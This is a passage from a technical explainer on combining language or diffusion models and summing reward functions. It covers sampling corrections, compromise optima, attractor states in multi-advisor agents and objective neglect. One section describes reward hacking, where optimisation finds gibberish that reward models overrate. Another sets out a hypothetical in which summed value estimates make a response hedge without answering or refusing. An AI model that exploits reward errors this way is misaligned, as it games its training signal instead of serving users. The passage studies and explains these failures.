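where q(y) is the chance that token-by-token sampling produces y, and Z_t is the sum of the products over all possible tokens at step t. Z_t is large when the experts agree about the next token. In the example, the second step has Z = 0.96 after "b" and 0.02 after "a". Renormalising discards these numbers, which are the only record of how badly the experts disagreed. If their product were the same for every response, token-by-token sampling would be exact.

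Sampling step by step can distort the distribution even when it never reaches a dead end. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example with one language model and a format rule. The model writes three binary digits, with all eight strings equally likely, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. A sampler that only blocks digits with no valid continuation gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because it picks 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, even though two valid strings begin with 0 and only one with 1. Developers often enforce formats such as JSON this way, so the output can be valid every time and still have the wrong distribution.

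Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the difference using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and collected 200 completions by multiplying the two next-token distributions. They calculated each completion's probability under the token-by-token product and under the product of whole-string probabilities. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words like "a" are likely under both prompts, so the token-by-token product favors them at the first step, even when they lead to nothing that suits a physicist and an author in particular.

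As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. These probabilities correlated at 0.958 with the whole-string product and at 0.090 with the token-by-token product. The second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The error is sometimes smaller. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one model to solve mathematics problems correctly and another to control the length of its answers, then combined them token by token. They compared the combinations with models trained directly on three weighted sums of the two rewards. The combinations were always within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained models in accuracy and within 15 tokens in average length, while the best single expert differed by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. The shared base model probably helps, because two experts that start from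 the same model and stay near it still agree about most tokens, whereas the physicist and author prompts lead to different names.

### Correcting diffusion models with MCMC

The summed score is the score of a different distribution from the noised product. In the example with two N(0, 1) experts, the sum −2x/(1 + t) is the score of a normal distribution with variance (1 + t)/2. At t = 0, this variance is 0.5, the correct value. The summed scores therefore define a sequence of distributions that ends at the intended product, but ordinary denoising steps don't turn each distribution in the sequence into the next.

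Du and colleagues solve this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making many small random moves. The simplest version moves a sample a short way along the score, adds a little noise, and repeats. With enough small moves, the samples approximately follow the distribution with that score. Du and colleagues make several moves at each noise level before going on to the next. A developer can do this with an existing diffusion model by repeating the denoising step at the same noise level.

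Du and colleagues' more accurate samplers add a Metropolis test, which compares the density before and after each move and sometimes rejects the move. The test requires the energy itself, but ordinary diffusion models provide only its gradient, so the team also trained diffusion models that output an energy.

A two-dimensional test with a known product shows that the sampler caused the error. Ordinary denoising produced samples with an average log-likelihood of −6.47 under the true product. A model with more denoising steps, using as much computation as MCMC, reached only −2.92. The simplest MCMC method reached 1.79, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which adds momentum to the moves, reached 2.72 with an energy model and the Metropolis test.

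Du and colleagues also trained models on CLEVR scenes labeled with one object's position, then combined the models to request up to five positions. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found every object in the right place.

| Positions requested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, ordinary denoising | 70.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| Energy model, ordinary denoising | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
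| Energy model, HMC with Metropolis test | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

HMC was much better throughout, but much of the improvement may come from correcting sampling errors other than the composition error. HMC gained 21 points over ordinary denoising with the same model even with one position, where there is nothing to combine, and 22 points with five.

The same applies to their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guided an image model with a separate classifier, and HMC raised the share of images matching the requested class from 19% to 95%. The classifier was trained on noisy images, so in principle its gradient was already the right correction at every noise level.

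These gains require more time and computing resources. According to Du and colleagues, MCMC can take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and energy models need twice the memory and computation.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many samples in parallel and moves computation towards the promising ones. For two language models, it works as follows:

1. Start several copies of the response, called particles, each with the same weight.
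2. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from the token-by-token product.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by Z_t, the number that renormalising would have discarded.
4. When the weights become very uneven, draw a new set of particles in proportion to them, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.

In the two-token example with 98% preferences, a particle that starts with "b" ends up with about 49 times the weight of one that starts with "a". SMC approaches the correct distribution as the number of particles grows, but with only a few it can miss the good branch entirely. Each particle has a 10% chance of starting with "b", so every particle starts with "a" in 35% of runs with ten particles and 0.5% of runs with fifty.

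Chan and colleagues tested SMC with ten particles, usually by combining two prompts for the same model. On a word-sorting task with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the better prompt alone and the token-by-token product were each right 26.2% of the time. SMC was right 28.5% of the time, although its confidence interval overlaps slightly with the token-by-token product's. For the product, runs that approximated the whole-string distribution more closely were mostly more accurate. Adding particles beyond about ten brought little further benefit.

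Generation time depends on the number of particles and on whether the models divide text into the same tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model producing JSON, one response took 0.33 seconds with a single prompt, 1.93 seconds with a token-by-token product, 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Models with different tokens have to be combined byte by byte, which took between 76 and 155 seconds with ten particles. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, models trained specifically for reasoning or the largest models, so their results are limited evidence of how well SMC would balance helpfulness and harmlessness in a long conversation.

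Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the same idea to images. Their method moves particles along the summed scores and uses energy functions to weight them, correcting for the difference from the intended product. To make the energy models easier to train, the researchers fitted them to existing diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this improved a measure of image quality from 6.17 to 3.01, where lower is better. The ordinary diffusion model used for the fitting scored 2.21.

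SMC recovered the correct product in a two-dimensional example where summed scores had failed. For faces, Thornton and colleagues trained one model on photographs of men and another on photographs of people with glasses, then combined them to generate a batch of 64 images. They show a selection of men with glasses but report no success rate, and some of the faces are repeated.

This repetition is a known weakness of SMC. In high dimensions, a few particles often receive nearly all the weight, and resampling fills the batch with their copies. MCMC avoids this, but its moves must run one after another, while SMC's particles can run in parallel. Thornton and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by adding MCMC moves after each resampling step to make the copies diverge.

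### What better sampling cannot repair

A more accurate sampler helps only if the formula describes what the developer wants. It probably would not help with the colour pairs that failed to combine in Bradley and colleagues' experiment, such as yellow and red, because the components themselves conflict.

Chan and colleagues' results show that the formula for combining models can limit accuracy even when sampling is exact. They tried averaging the models' probabilities as well as multiplying them. An exact sampler for an equal average of two models is as accurate as the two models are on average, so it cannot beat the better one. Using more particles only brings the result closer to that average. Multiplying can beat the better model, but it is not guaranteed to. On school mathematics problems with a Qwen model, one prompt was right 84.8% of the time and the other 66.8%, while SMC on their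 product scored 77.2%, which is worse than using the better prompt alone.

Exact sampling also does not correct errors in the experts themselves. Each expert implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of its probability ratio to the base model. Suppose the weighted sum of these implied rewards differs from the intended total by at most ε on every response, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the exact product to the intended optimum is then at most ε²/(2β²). For an ε of 0.1, this bound is 0.005 when β is 1 but 0.5 when β is 0.1. Small errors in the experts can therefore do much more harm when the KL penalty is weak, and no sampler can detect them because it has access only to the experts.

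In *CMAD*, Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2026) object to choosing a product of the models and then sampling it well. They see no reason why a model of realistic images and a model of faithfulness to a prompt should be combined by a product, a geometric average or any other fixed formula. They propose instead to define a loss on the finished output and train small corrections that steer several diffusion models together towards a low loss. A penalty on the size of the corrections keeps each model near its original behaviour.

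Barbano and colleagues ran a small test in which two or three models each drew a horizontal stripe of a handwritten digit. The loss combined a classifier's score for the whole digit with a penalty for visible seams. When three models drew a zero, the classifier recognised 99.8% of the results, compared with 98.0% for a simpler method that followed the gradient of the loss during generation. The images looked more natural but were less varied. They did not compare their method with MCMC or SMC on a product.

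A developer who defines the loss directly doesn't have to guess a formula for the combined distribution, but still has to write the loss. For images and prompts, Barbano and colleagues give the example λ_real · ℓ_real + λ_align · ℓ_align, a weighted sum of one loss for realism and one for faithfulness to the prompt. The developer is again adding separate objectives, and the output with the lowest total loss may be poor on both.

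## Optima that satisfy none of the objectives

Even with exact sampling and accurate components, a sum can be highest at an output that every component rates poorly. In the simplest case, two experts are normal distributions on a line, with variance 1 and means −3 and +3. Their energies are (x + 3)²/2 and (x − 3)²/2, which add up to x² + 9. The product of their densities is therefore proportional to exp(−x²), a normal distribution with variance 0.5 that peaks at 0. At 0, each expert's density is exp(−4.5), or about 1%, of its maximum.

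An output counts as good for an expert here if it lies within two standard deviations of that expert's centre, as about 95% of the expert's own samples do. No output is good for both experts, and the product's peak and 84% of its samples are good for neither. The product peaks at the midpoint because each expert's energy grows with the square of the distance from its centre. Moving from the midpoint at 0 to the first expert's centre at −3 lowers the first expert's energy by 4.5 but raises the second's by 13.5.

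The product has the same shape however much the experts conflict. Its variance would be 0.5 whether the two centres coincided or lay 600 apart, because multiplying treats each expert as further evidence, which narrows the distribution even when it contradicts the earlier evidence. The disagreement affects only the normalising constant, which is about 8,100 times smaller here than for two experts with the same centre, and renormalising removes that difference. A developer can still detect the problem by comparing each expert's average energy on its own samples (0.5) with its average energy on samples from the product (4.75).

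Changing the weights moves the peak to a weighted average of the centres. The peak stays outside both two-standard-deviation ranges unless one weight is at least twice the other, in which case the output satisfies only one objective.

For a language model, x might represent how much detail a response to a dangerous question gives. If one reward model scores refusals highest and another scores complete professional guidance highest, the sum could be highest for a partial answer that is too vague for a professional and still risky to give to someone who might misuse it. In the wasps' nest example, by contrast, the middle response was the best. Whether a compromise is desirable depends on what the intermediate responses are like, and the sum contains no information about that beyond the component scores.

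A base model that rarely produces compromises offers some protection, but the protection disappears if the KL penalty is too weak. Suppose the base model is an equal mixture of the two experts, and the rewards are the experts' log-densities. With a KL penalty weight of β = 2, the optimum π* has peaks near −1.5 and +1.5, each good by one expert's standard. At β = 1, the peaks move to about −1 and +1, the edges of the two ranges. Once β falls to 0.25, they merge into a single peak at 0, which satisfies neither objective.

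### Compromise or neglect

The midpoint has the lowest total energy only because the individual energies rise ever more steeply with distance. A saturating energy, such as 1 − exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the expert's centre, levels off instead. It is close to 0 near the centre and close to 1 far away, so an output that is already bad can get worse with almost no increase in energy. The table compares three energies for the same two centres.

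| Energy at distance d | Total at either centre | Total at the midpoint | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d²/2 | 18 | 9 | At the midpoint |
| d | 6 | 6 | Anywhere between the centres |
| 1 − exp(−d²/2) | 1.00 | 1.98 | Almost exactly at either centre |

With the saturating energies, the total at the midpoint is close to 2, the worst possible value. The minimum satisfies one expert completely and leaves the other unsatisfied.

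Neither squared nor saturating energies work in every case. If the two experts' centres are three apart, the midpoint is 1.5 from each, which is good by both standards, and squared energies select it. Saturating energies give the midpoint a total of 1.35, compared with 0.99 at either centre, so minimising the total satisfies only one expert although an output exists that satisfies both. They favour the midpoint only when the centres are less than two apart. When the experts are far apart, squared energies fail in the opposite way, selecting a compromise even though none is acceptable. Concave transformations of reward, which penalise a low score more heavily the lower it falls, also push a sum towards the middle and carry the same risk.

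Many scorers used in practice have a lowest possible score, so they level off. The format term in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, for example, never deducts more than 2 points, however broken a response's tags are. Bradley–Terry rewards have no such limit, but their shape depends on how raters judge poor responses. If raters split evenly over which of two bad responses is worse, the model learns nearly equal rewards for both, and the energy levels off. If 90% of raters prefer the better response at each step down in quality, the reward falls by 2.2 each time, and the energy rises in a straight line. For the energy to curve upwards like d²/2, raters must agree more strongly as the responses get worse. Summing the same two objectives could therefore produce a compromise between them or neglect of one, depending on which bad responses the raters compared.

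*Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) solves reasoning problems by learning an energy for one small constraint and adding up copies of it across a larger problem. Adding many unconstrained neural networks can make the total hard to minimise, so the paper uses convex energies. Their sum is also convex, which means it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. But convexity only makes the lowest total easier to find. If two convex constraints conflict, the lowest total is a compromise, such as the midpoint between their optima, that may satisfy neither.

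### Samples on a ring

The same effect appears with learned energies. In *Energy Generative Modeling*, Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026) trained two energies on separate sets of points in a plane. The points for energy A clustered around the four corners (±3, ±3), and those for energy B around (0, ±4) and (±4, 0). They added the two energies without retraining them and drew 5,000 samples from the result. The samples formed a ring between A's clusters and B's, because no point is a peak of both distributions.

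The formula predicts this result. If all the clusters were normal distributions of the same width, multiplying the two mixtures would give eight main peaks, each halfway between a corner and a neighbouring B centre and about 1.6 from both. The narrower the original clusters, the less these peaks resemble anything in either dataset. More generally, Dai and Du point out that a product's peaks can occupy a small region far from every component's peaks, which also makes them harder for a sampler to find.

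Neither the sampler nor the training probably caused the problem. Wang and colleagues used the simplest form of MCMC on a single fixed energy, which avoids the error of adding diffusion scores at different noise levels. The trained energies also located their clusters well. When the researchers subtracted 0.35 times energy A from energy B to sample B without A, 4,973 of 5,000 samples fell within 1.5 of a B centre and none fell within 1.5 of an A centre.

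The third combination in the experiment was an "or", with the energy −log(exp(−U_A) + exp(−U_B)), which is low wherever either component is low. It placed samples near both sets of clusters. A developer who would accept either kind of output, and knows that no output can be both, may want an "or" instead of a sum. However, adding a constant to one energy changes that component's share of the samples in an "or", though it would not affect a sum's distribution. In the experiment, a small offset of this kind shifted the samples towards B.

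### Optima that depend on extrapolation

The calculation for the two experts used their exact densities. A model that learned the first expert's energy from samples would have little data near the midpoint, since only about one in 740 of that expert's samples falls above 0. The second expert's model would have the same problem. When objectives conflict, the sum tends to favour outputs unlike those either model was trained on, so the location of the optimum depends on how the models extrapolate.

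Let the learned reward for objective i be r_i + ε_i, where r_i is the reward the developer intended and ε_i is the error. Training raises the weighted sum of these learned rewards and cannot separate r_i from ε_i. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, explains that optimisation can concentrate on responses whose errors are large and positive, even if the reward model is accurate on average. The reward model therefore has to be reliable on the responses that training favours, not only on held-out comparisons.

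Some errors, such as a constant added to every reward, do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error matters when it is larger on the behaviour that optimisation favours.

The size of the error also changes during training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as decision-dependent, because optimisation changes the responses and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard method may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data, since those data come from the model as it was before reward training.

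Even leading reward models can give high scores to very poor text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for poor responses that would score highly, and succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best reward models then available. These responses included text without punctuation and text with random words in the middle. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that the top-ranked reward model on a public benchmark could score meaningless text above good reference answers. The same model gave random text low scores, so unfamiliar text alone was not enough to cause the errors, which appeared only under optimisation.

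These experiments each targeted a single reward model, but a sum includes the errors of all its components. If each of ten reward models badly overrates one response in 10,000, and no two overrate the same one, then one response in 1,000 has an inflated total. When several reward models measure the same objective, averaging them can dilute such an error, though Bukharin and colleagues note that ensembles slow reward hacking without preventing it. Models of different objectives are less useful for correcting an error, because a correct harmlessness score is no evidence about helpfulness.

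A correct penalty from one reward model may also be too small to offset another's error. Suppose a good response has rewards of 3 and 3, and a nonsensical one deserves −5 on both objectives. If the first reward model mistakenly gives the nonsense 20 and the second correctly gives it −5, its total is 15, against 6 for the good response. The base model can still keep the nonsense from appearing. If it considers the nonsense a trillion times less likely than the good response, then at β = 1 the rewards multiply the odds of nonsense by only about 8,100, which leaves it very unlikely. At β = 0.1 they multiply the odds by about 10³⁹, which makes the nonsense far more likely than the good response.

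Drug designers face the same problem. Their objectives include computed scores for biological activity, binding, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* warns that strong optimisation can push these scores into regions where they no longer reflect the intended goals. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) propose a way to avoid this in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*.

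One remedy is to train the reward model on its own mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the overrated responses to the training comparisons, marked as the worse option, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search for such responses no longer succeeded. Language models could then train against the new reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* instead reweights the existing comparisons to resemble the current language model's responses. This improved the reward model's accuracy on those responses without new data.

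Penalising uncertain rewards is less dependable. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models for the same purpose, using different random seeds, and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed. Disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the responses found by their search. Disagreement can therefore expose extreme errors, but penalising it would add noise on ordinary responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* reports that a standard form of pessimism about rewards did worse than ordinary PPO, even when each method was judged at its best point in training.

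For summed rewards, the most informative new comparisons would probably be between responses from a model already trained on the sum, because those responses lie where the components have the least data. Raters would also see any bad compromises and could rate them lower, which would change the shape of the energies around the midpoint.

### Goals that hold an agent in place

Both mechanisms described so far can affect a single response, because the finished text that a reward model scores highest may be a poor compromise or the product of an error. They can also affect agents, since a reward model may score a whole sequence of actions. A third mechanism requires a series of decisions and arises when a developer adds separate estimates of future reward.

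*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in an agent that, like Russell and Zimdars's, takes the action with the largest sum of separately learned action values. The learners, called advisors, each have their own reward and usually train by Q-learning, which computes each advisor's values as if that advisor alone chose every later action. Laroche and colleagues call this *egocentric* planning.

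Consider an agent at a junction of three corridors. Each corridor has a goal worth 1 point at a distance of d steps, and the agent can also stand still. A reward on the first step keeps its full value, and each further step of delay multiplies it by γ. For a single advisor, there are three possibilities:

- Entering the corridor with its own goal is worth γ^(d−1), because the reward arrives on step d.
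- Standing still is worth γ^d, because the reward arrives one step later.
- Entering another corridor is worth γ^(d+1), because the agent has to come back first.

Standing still therefore has a total of 3γ^d, and entering any corridor has a total of γ^(d−1) + 2γ^(d+1). Dividing both by γ^(d−1) shows that standing still has the higher total when 3γ > 1 + 2γ², or (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0. This holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1, whatever the distance. Laroche and colleagues' example has d = 2, with totals of 3γ² and γ + 2γ³, and gives the same threshold. The table shows the values at γ = 0.9.

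| Action | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Advisor 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter corridor 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.36 |
| Stand still | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

Standing still ranks second for every advisor, but it has the highest summed value by a small margin. The agent faces the same situation at the next step and stands still again, so it never earns anything. Visiting all three goals in turn is the best plan and is worth γ + γ⁵ + γ⁹, or 1.88. Waiting one step first is worth 1.69. The sums overestimate the value of both options, but the error is larger for waiting.

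This happens because egocentric planning does two operations in the wrong order. The agent can take only one action at each future step, so the correct calculation adds the advisors' values for each action and then picks the highest total. Egocentric planning picks the best action for each advisor and then adds the values, as though the agent could walk down three corridors at once. The error is largest where the advisors disagree most, as they do at the junction.

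Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if the best available total is lower than γ times the sum of the advisors' separate best values. In such a state, wasting a step and then satisfying every advisor looks better than anything the agent can do. In the example, an agent pushed one step into a corridor, with the goal now one step ahead, is drawn back to the junction because the sum is 2.43 for returning and 2.31 for going on. Random exploration and better tie-breaking therefore don't solve the problem. An agent can also be trapped while moving, if it stays within a group of attractors and never reaches a goal.

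More corridors make attractors more likely. With n corridors, the calculation above gives a threshold of 1/(n − 1), so ten corridors trap the agent at any γ above 0.11, while two corridors never do. A theorem in the paper shows that if the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, a state cannot be an attractor when γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. For actually getting stuck, the paper raises the limit to 1/(|A| − 2), because one action has to keep the agent in place. With n corridors plus standing still, |A| is n + 1, so this limit matches the threshold of 1/(n − 1).

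Even two goals can give standing still the highest summed value if reaching one rules out the other. Suppose the goals are worth r₁ and r₂, each is one step away, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. Standing still has a summed value of γ(r₁ + r₂), where γ is the discount factor, so it beats moving to either goal when γ is greater than the larger reward divided by r₁ + r₂. For equal rewards this means any γ above 0.5, and for rewards of 3 and 1 any γ above 0.75.

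A task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any advisor than losing a turn, because standing still then cannot have the highest summed value. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling resources among separate jobs, where work on one job doesn't undo progress on another. Navigation doesn't meet this condition, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another.

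### The fruit-collection experiments

Laroche and colleagues tested the theory in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, about half of which hold a fruit worth 1 point. Two ghosts move at random, and touching one costs 10 points. A game ends when the agent has eaten every fruit or after 300 steps. Each possible fruit position and each ghost has its own advisor. The best possible average score is 37.5, and random play scores about −80.

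At γ = 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It avoided the ghosts perfectly but scored barely better than a simple linear baseline. At γ = 0.4, the same design was close to optimal. This fits the theory, which puts the threshold for getting stuck at 0.5 in this four-action game.

However, a low discount factor (γ) is a fragile solution. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.39 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.0003 at γ = 0.4, so a little noise can hide that value. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent with the low γ did worse than a method using γ = 0.9, even when the noise for that method had 100 times the variance.

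Separate values are appealing because they are easier to learn. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but a fruit advisor needs to know only which of 76 positions the agent occupies. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a small grid with five fruits. With exact values, planning for the total reward led to much better behaviour than adding egocentric values. But the networks learned the egocentric values more easily, and performance with these learned values fell sharply only as γ approached 1.

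### Making the estimates share a future

Separate action values add up correctly only if they are all based on the same future behaviour, so the remedies make every advisor use the same assumption about that behaviour.

Russell and Zimdars do this with Sarsa, a learning rule that updates a value using the action the agent actually takes next. Every learner then learns from what the whole agent did, as Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent kept standing still at the junction, all three estimates for standing still would fall towards zero. The agent would then prefer any corridor whose estimated total remained higher.

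Evaluating every objective on the same future actions need not reduce performance. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* added separate values for each reward component to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. Across eight environments, the best version did slightly better than the original. A simpler version did worse, partly because it made the reverse of the egocentric mistake. Soft actor-critic keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. The simpler version chose the lower estimate separately for each component, which mixed numbers from different networks and made the total too low. The researchers fixed this by taking all the components from whichever network had the lower total.

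Laroche and colleagues examine two other remedies. One is *agnostic* planning, in which every advisor assumes that all later actions are random. Because the advisors share this assumption, there are no attractors, but the assumption is unrealistic. The agent would avoid crossing a bridge, for example, because random steps there often end in a fall. In Pac-Boy, the agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit because its estimates exaggerated the danger from distant ghosts.

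In *empathic* planning, each advisor computes its values as if the agent will always choose the action with the largest sum, which is how the agent actually chooses. If every advisor observes the full state, this leads to the optimal policy for the total reward. In Pac-Boy, each fruit advisor observes only the agent's position and its own fruit, so it has to approximate how the other fruits will affect the agent's moves, and the guarantee no longer applies. The method still worked in every test and played close to optimally after 10 of the 50 training periods, although it sometimes had trouble with the last few fruits.

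### When writing is a series of decisions

Attractors can arise when a developer trains a separate value model for each objective and adds the estimates during generation. Training on a summed reward doesn't create them by itself, even for an agent that takes many steps, because the algorithm estimates the future value of one total under one policy. Each objective is therefore valued under the same future behavior.

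This could happen within a single response if the value estimates guide it token by token, because each token is then an action. Suppose a request allows either a full answer, worth 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, or a refusal, worth 0 and 1. If each value model estimates the best result its own objective could still achieve, the estimates sum to 2 for an opening that commits to neither option and to 1 for an opening that commits to either. Without discounting, they also sum to 2 after every further noncommittal sentence. The response could then keep hedging until it reached the length limit, without answering or refusing. Value models trained on the combined system's own responses would avoid this, because they would learn what such openings lead to.

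## How one objective comes to be ignored

A more ordinary failure is for one objective to have almost no effect on the trained model. When Wang and colleagues trained language models on the plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, the models usually lost on one of the two, according to a separate evaluator model.

Summing rewards can cause one objective to be ignored in two ways. Separately trained rewards have no common unit, so one may affect the total far more than anyone intended. A high score on one objective can also make up for a low score on another, even when the units match.

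### The unit of a Bradley–Terry reward

The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so a raw score of 3 is not evidence that a response is good. The arbitrary zero does not cause problems when rewards are summed, because adding a constant that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy π*.

The size of reward gaps causes more trouble, because it depends on how consistently labellers agree. If a share p of them prefers the better of two responses, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose labellers agree 95% of the time about which of two typical responses is less harmful, but only 70% of the time about which is more helpful. The gaps are then 2.94 and 0.85, so harmlessness counts about 3.5 times as much as helpfulness in an unweighted sum.

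Suppose one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, each by the typical gap. The more harmless response scores 2.10 higher in total. Training multiplies its odds against the other response by about 8 at β = 1, and by more than a billion at β = 0.1. Helpfulness then matters only between responses that are almost equally harmless.

Nobody chose the factor of 3.5. Agreement between labellers measures how easy a comparison is, and an easy comparison may be about something trivial. For example, labellers might agree almost perfectly about which of two answers contains a swear word, but disagree about which one explains a diagnosis better.

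Careless labelling changes the factor too. If labellers decide 30% of the harmlessness comparisons by tossing a coin, agreement falls from 95% to 81.5% and the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.48. Harmlessness loses about half its influence on the sum, even though the responses and the developer's priorities haven't changed.

The mismatch can be worse when the scorers differ in kind. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on image generation, combines a Bradley–Terry preference reward with a checklist that scores faithfulness to the prompt as 0 or 1. Such a score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, while a Bradley–Terry reward has no upper limit. According to the paper, the reward with the highest variance dominates, and the weight between the two is extremely hard to tune. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also warns that naively summing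 rewards on different scales can make the total unstable and hard to optimise.

Both papers divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on the rescaled combination improved both. But rescaling only gives the rewards equal spread, so a developer who cares more about one of them still has to choose a weight.

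### When a difference in scale becomes neglect

An objective with a small scale can still improve if it doesn't conflict with the others. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for this. Consider a small step of training that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηR), where R is the total reward and η is small. The average of reward r_i then changes by approximately

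η · Cov(r_i, R),

where the covariance is over the model's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The objective improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it, and gets worse if they tend to score badly.

For an unweighted sum of two rewards with standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2 and correlation ρ, the covariance for the first is

Cov(r_1, r_1 + r_2) = σ_1² + ρσ_1σ_2.

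Training on the sum lowers average helpfulness at first when ρ, the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, is below −σ_1/σ_2, where σ_1 and σ_2 are their respective standard deviations. If the two standard deviations are equal, neither reward can get worse at first, however strongly they conflict. If harmlessness varies 3.5 times as much as helpfulness, average helpfulness starts to fall once the correlation is below −0.29. A fairly mild conflict is therefore enough to make the model less helpful, even though helpfulness is part of the sum.

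The condition applies only to the next small step. The covariance changes as the model changes, so an objective may improve early in training and decline later.

### Ratings with high entropy

Bradley–Terry training shrinks a reward when its labels are noisy. Direct ratings may lack this protection, because an erratic judge can still use the whole scale. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ENCORE* for safety rules such as "the response should not stereotype".

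They chose ten rules and had a large language model rate both responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. People had already marked the better response in every pair. For each rule, the researchers calculated two quantities:

- **Entropy**, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of ratings at each level. It is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale.
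- **Accuracy**, the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred got the higher rating.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one of the two datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together. An equal-weight sum may therefore give a lot of influence to the rules that are worst at telling good responses from bad ones. (Entropy is only a rough guide to influence, since ratings split between the two ends of the scale have high variance but low entropy.)

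ENCORE weights each rule in proportion to exp(−H/τ), where H is the rule's entropy and τ is 2 by default. This is a mild correction, because two rules whose entropies differ by 1 get weights that differ by a factor of 1.65. Li and colleagues compared these weights with others on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

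| Weights on the ten rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4% |
| Random weights | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Weights chosen by a trained network | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. No other task changed by more than two points. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights.

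Li and colleagues also prove that if a developer learns the weights from comparisons, a rule that doesn't rate better responses higher will keep a weight near zero. This supports giving low weights to uninformative rules, but a high-entropy rule isn't necessarily uninformative. It could spread its ratings evenly over the scale and still rate the better response higher every time. The link between high entropy and lack of information is an empirical finding about these rules and datasets.

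Entropy also doesn't measure importance, so ENCORE would give a reliable rule about a minor harm more weight than an unreliable rule about a grave one. It discounts noise, but the developer has to set priorities separately.

### Three responses and no good weights

Suppose helpfulness and safety are scored in comparable units from 0 to 1, both scorers are accurate, and a score of 0.4 is acceptable on either. The model can give three responses.

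| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only C is acceptable on both objectives, but no weights give it the highest total. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.45 for C. For any w, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores higher than C.

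Equal weights give C its best chance. If the base model considers all three responses equally likely, the probability of C after training is

1 / (1 + 2 exp(0.05/β)).

This is about 15% at β = 0.05 and 0.3% at β = 0.01. It is below a third at every β, so training on the sum always makes C less likely.

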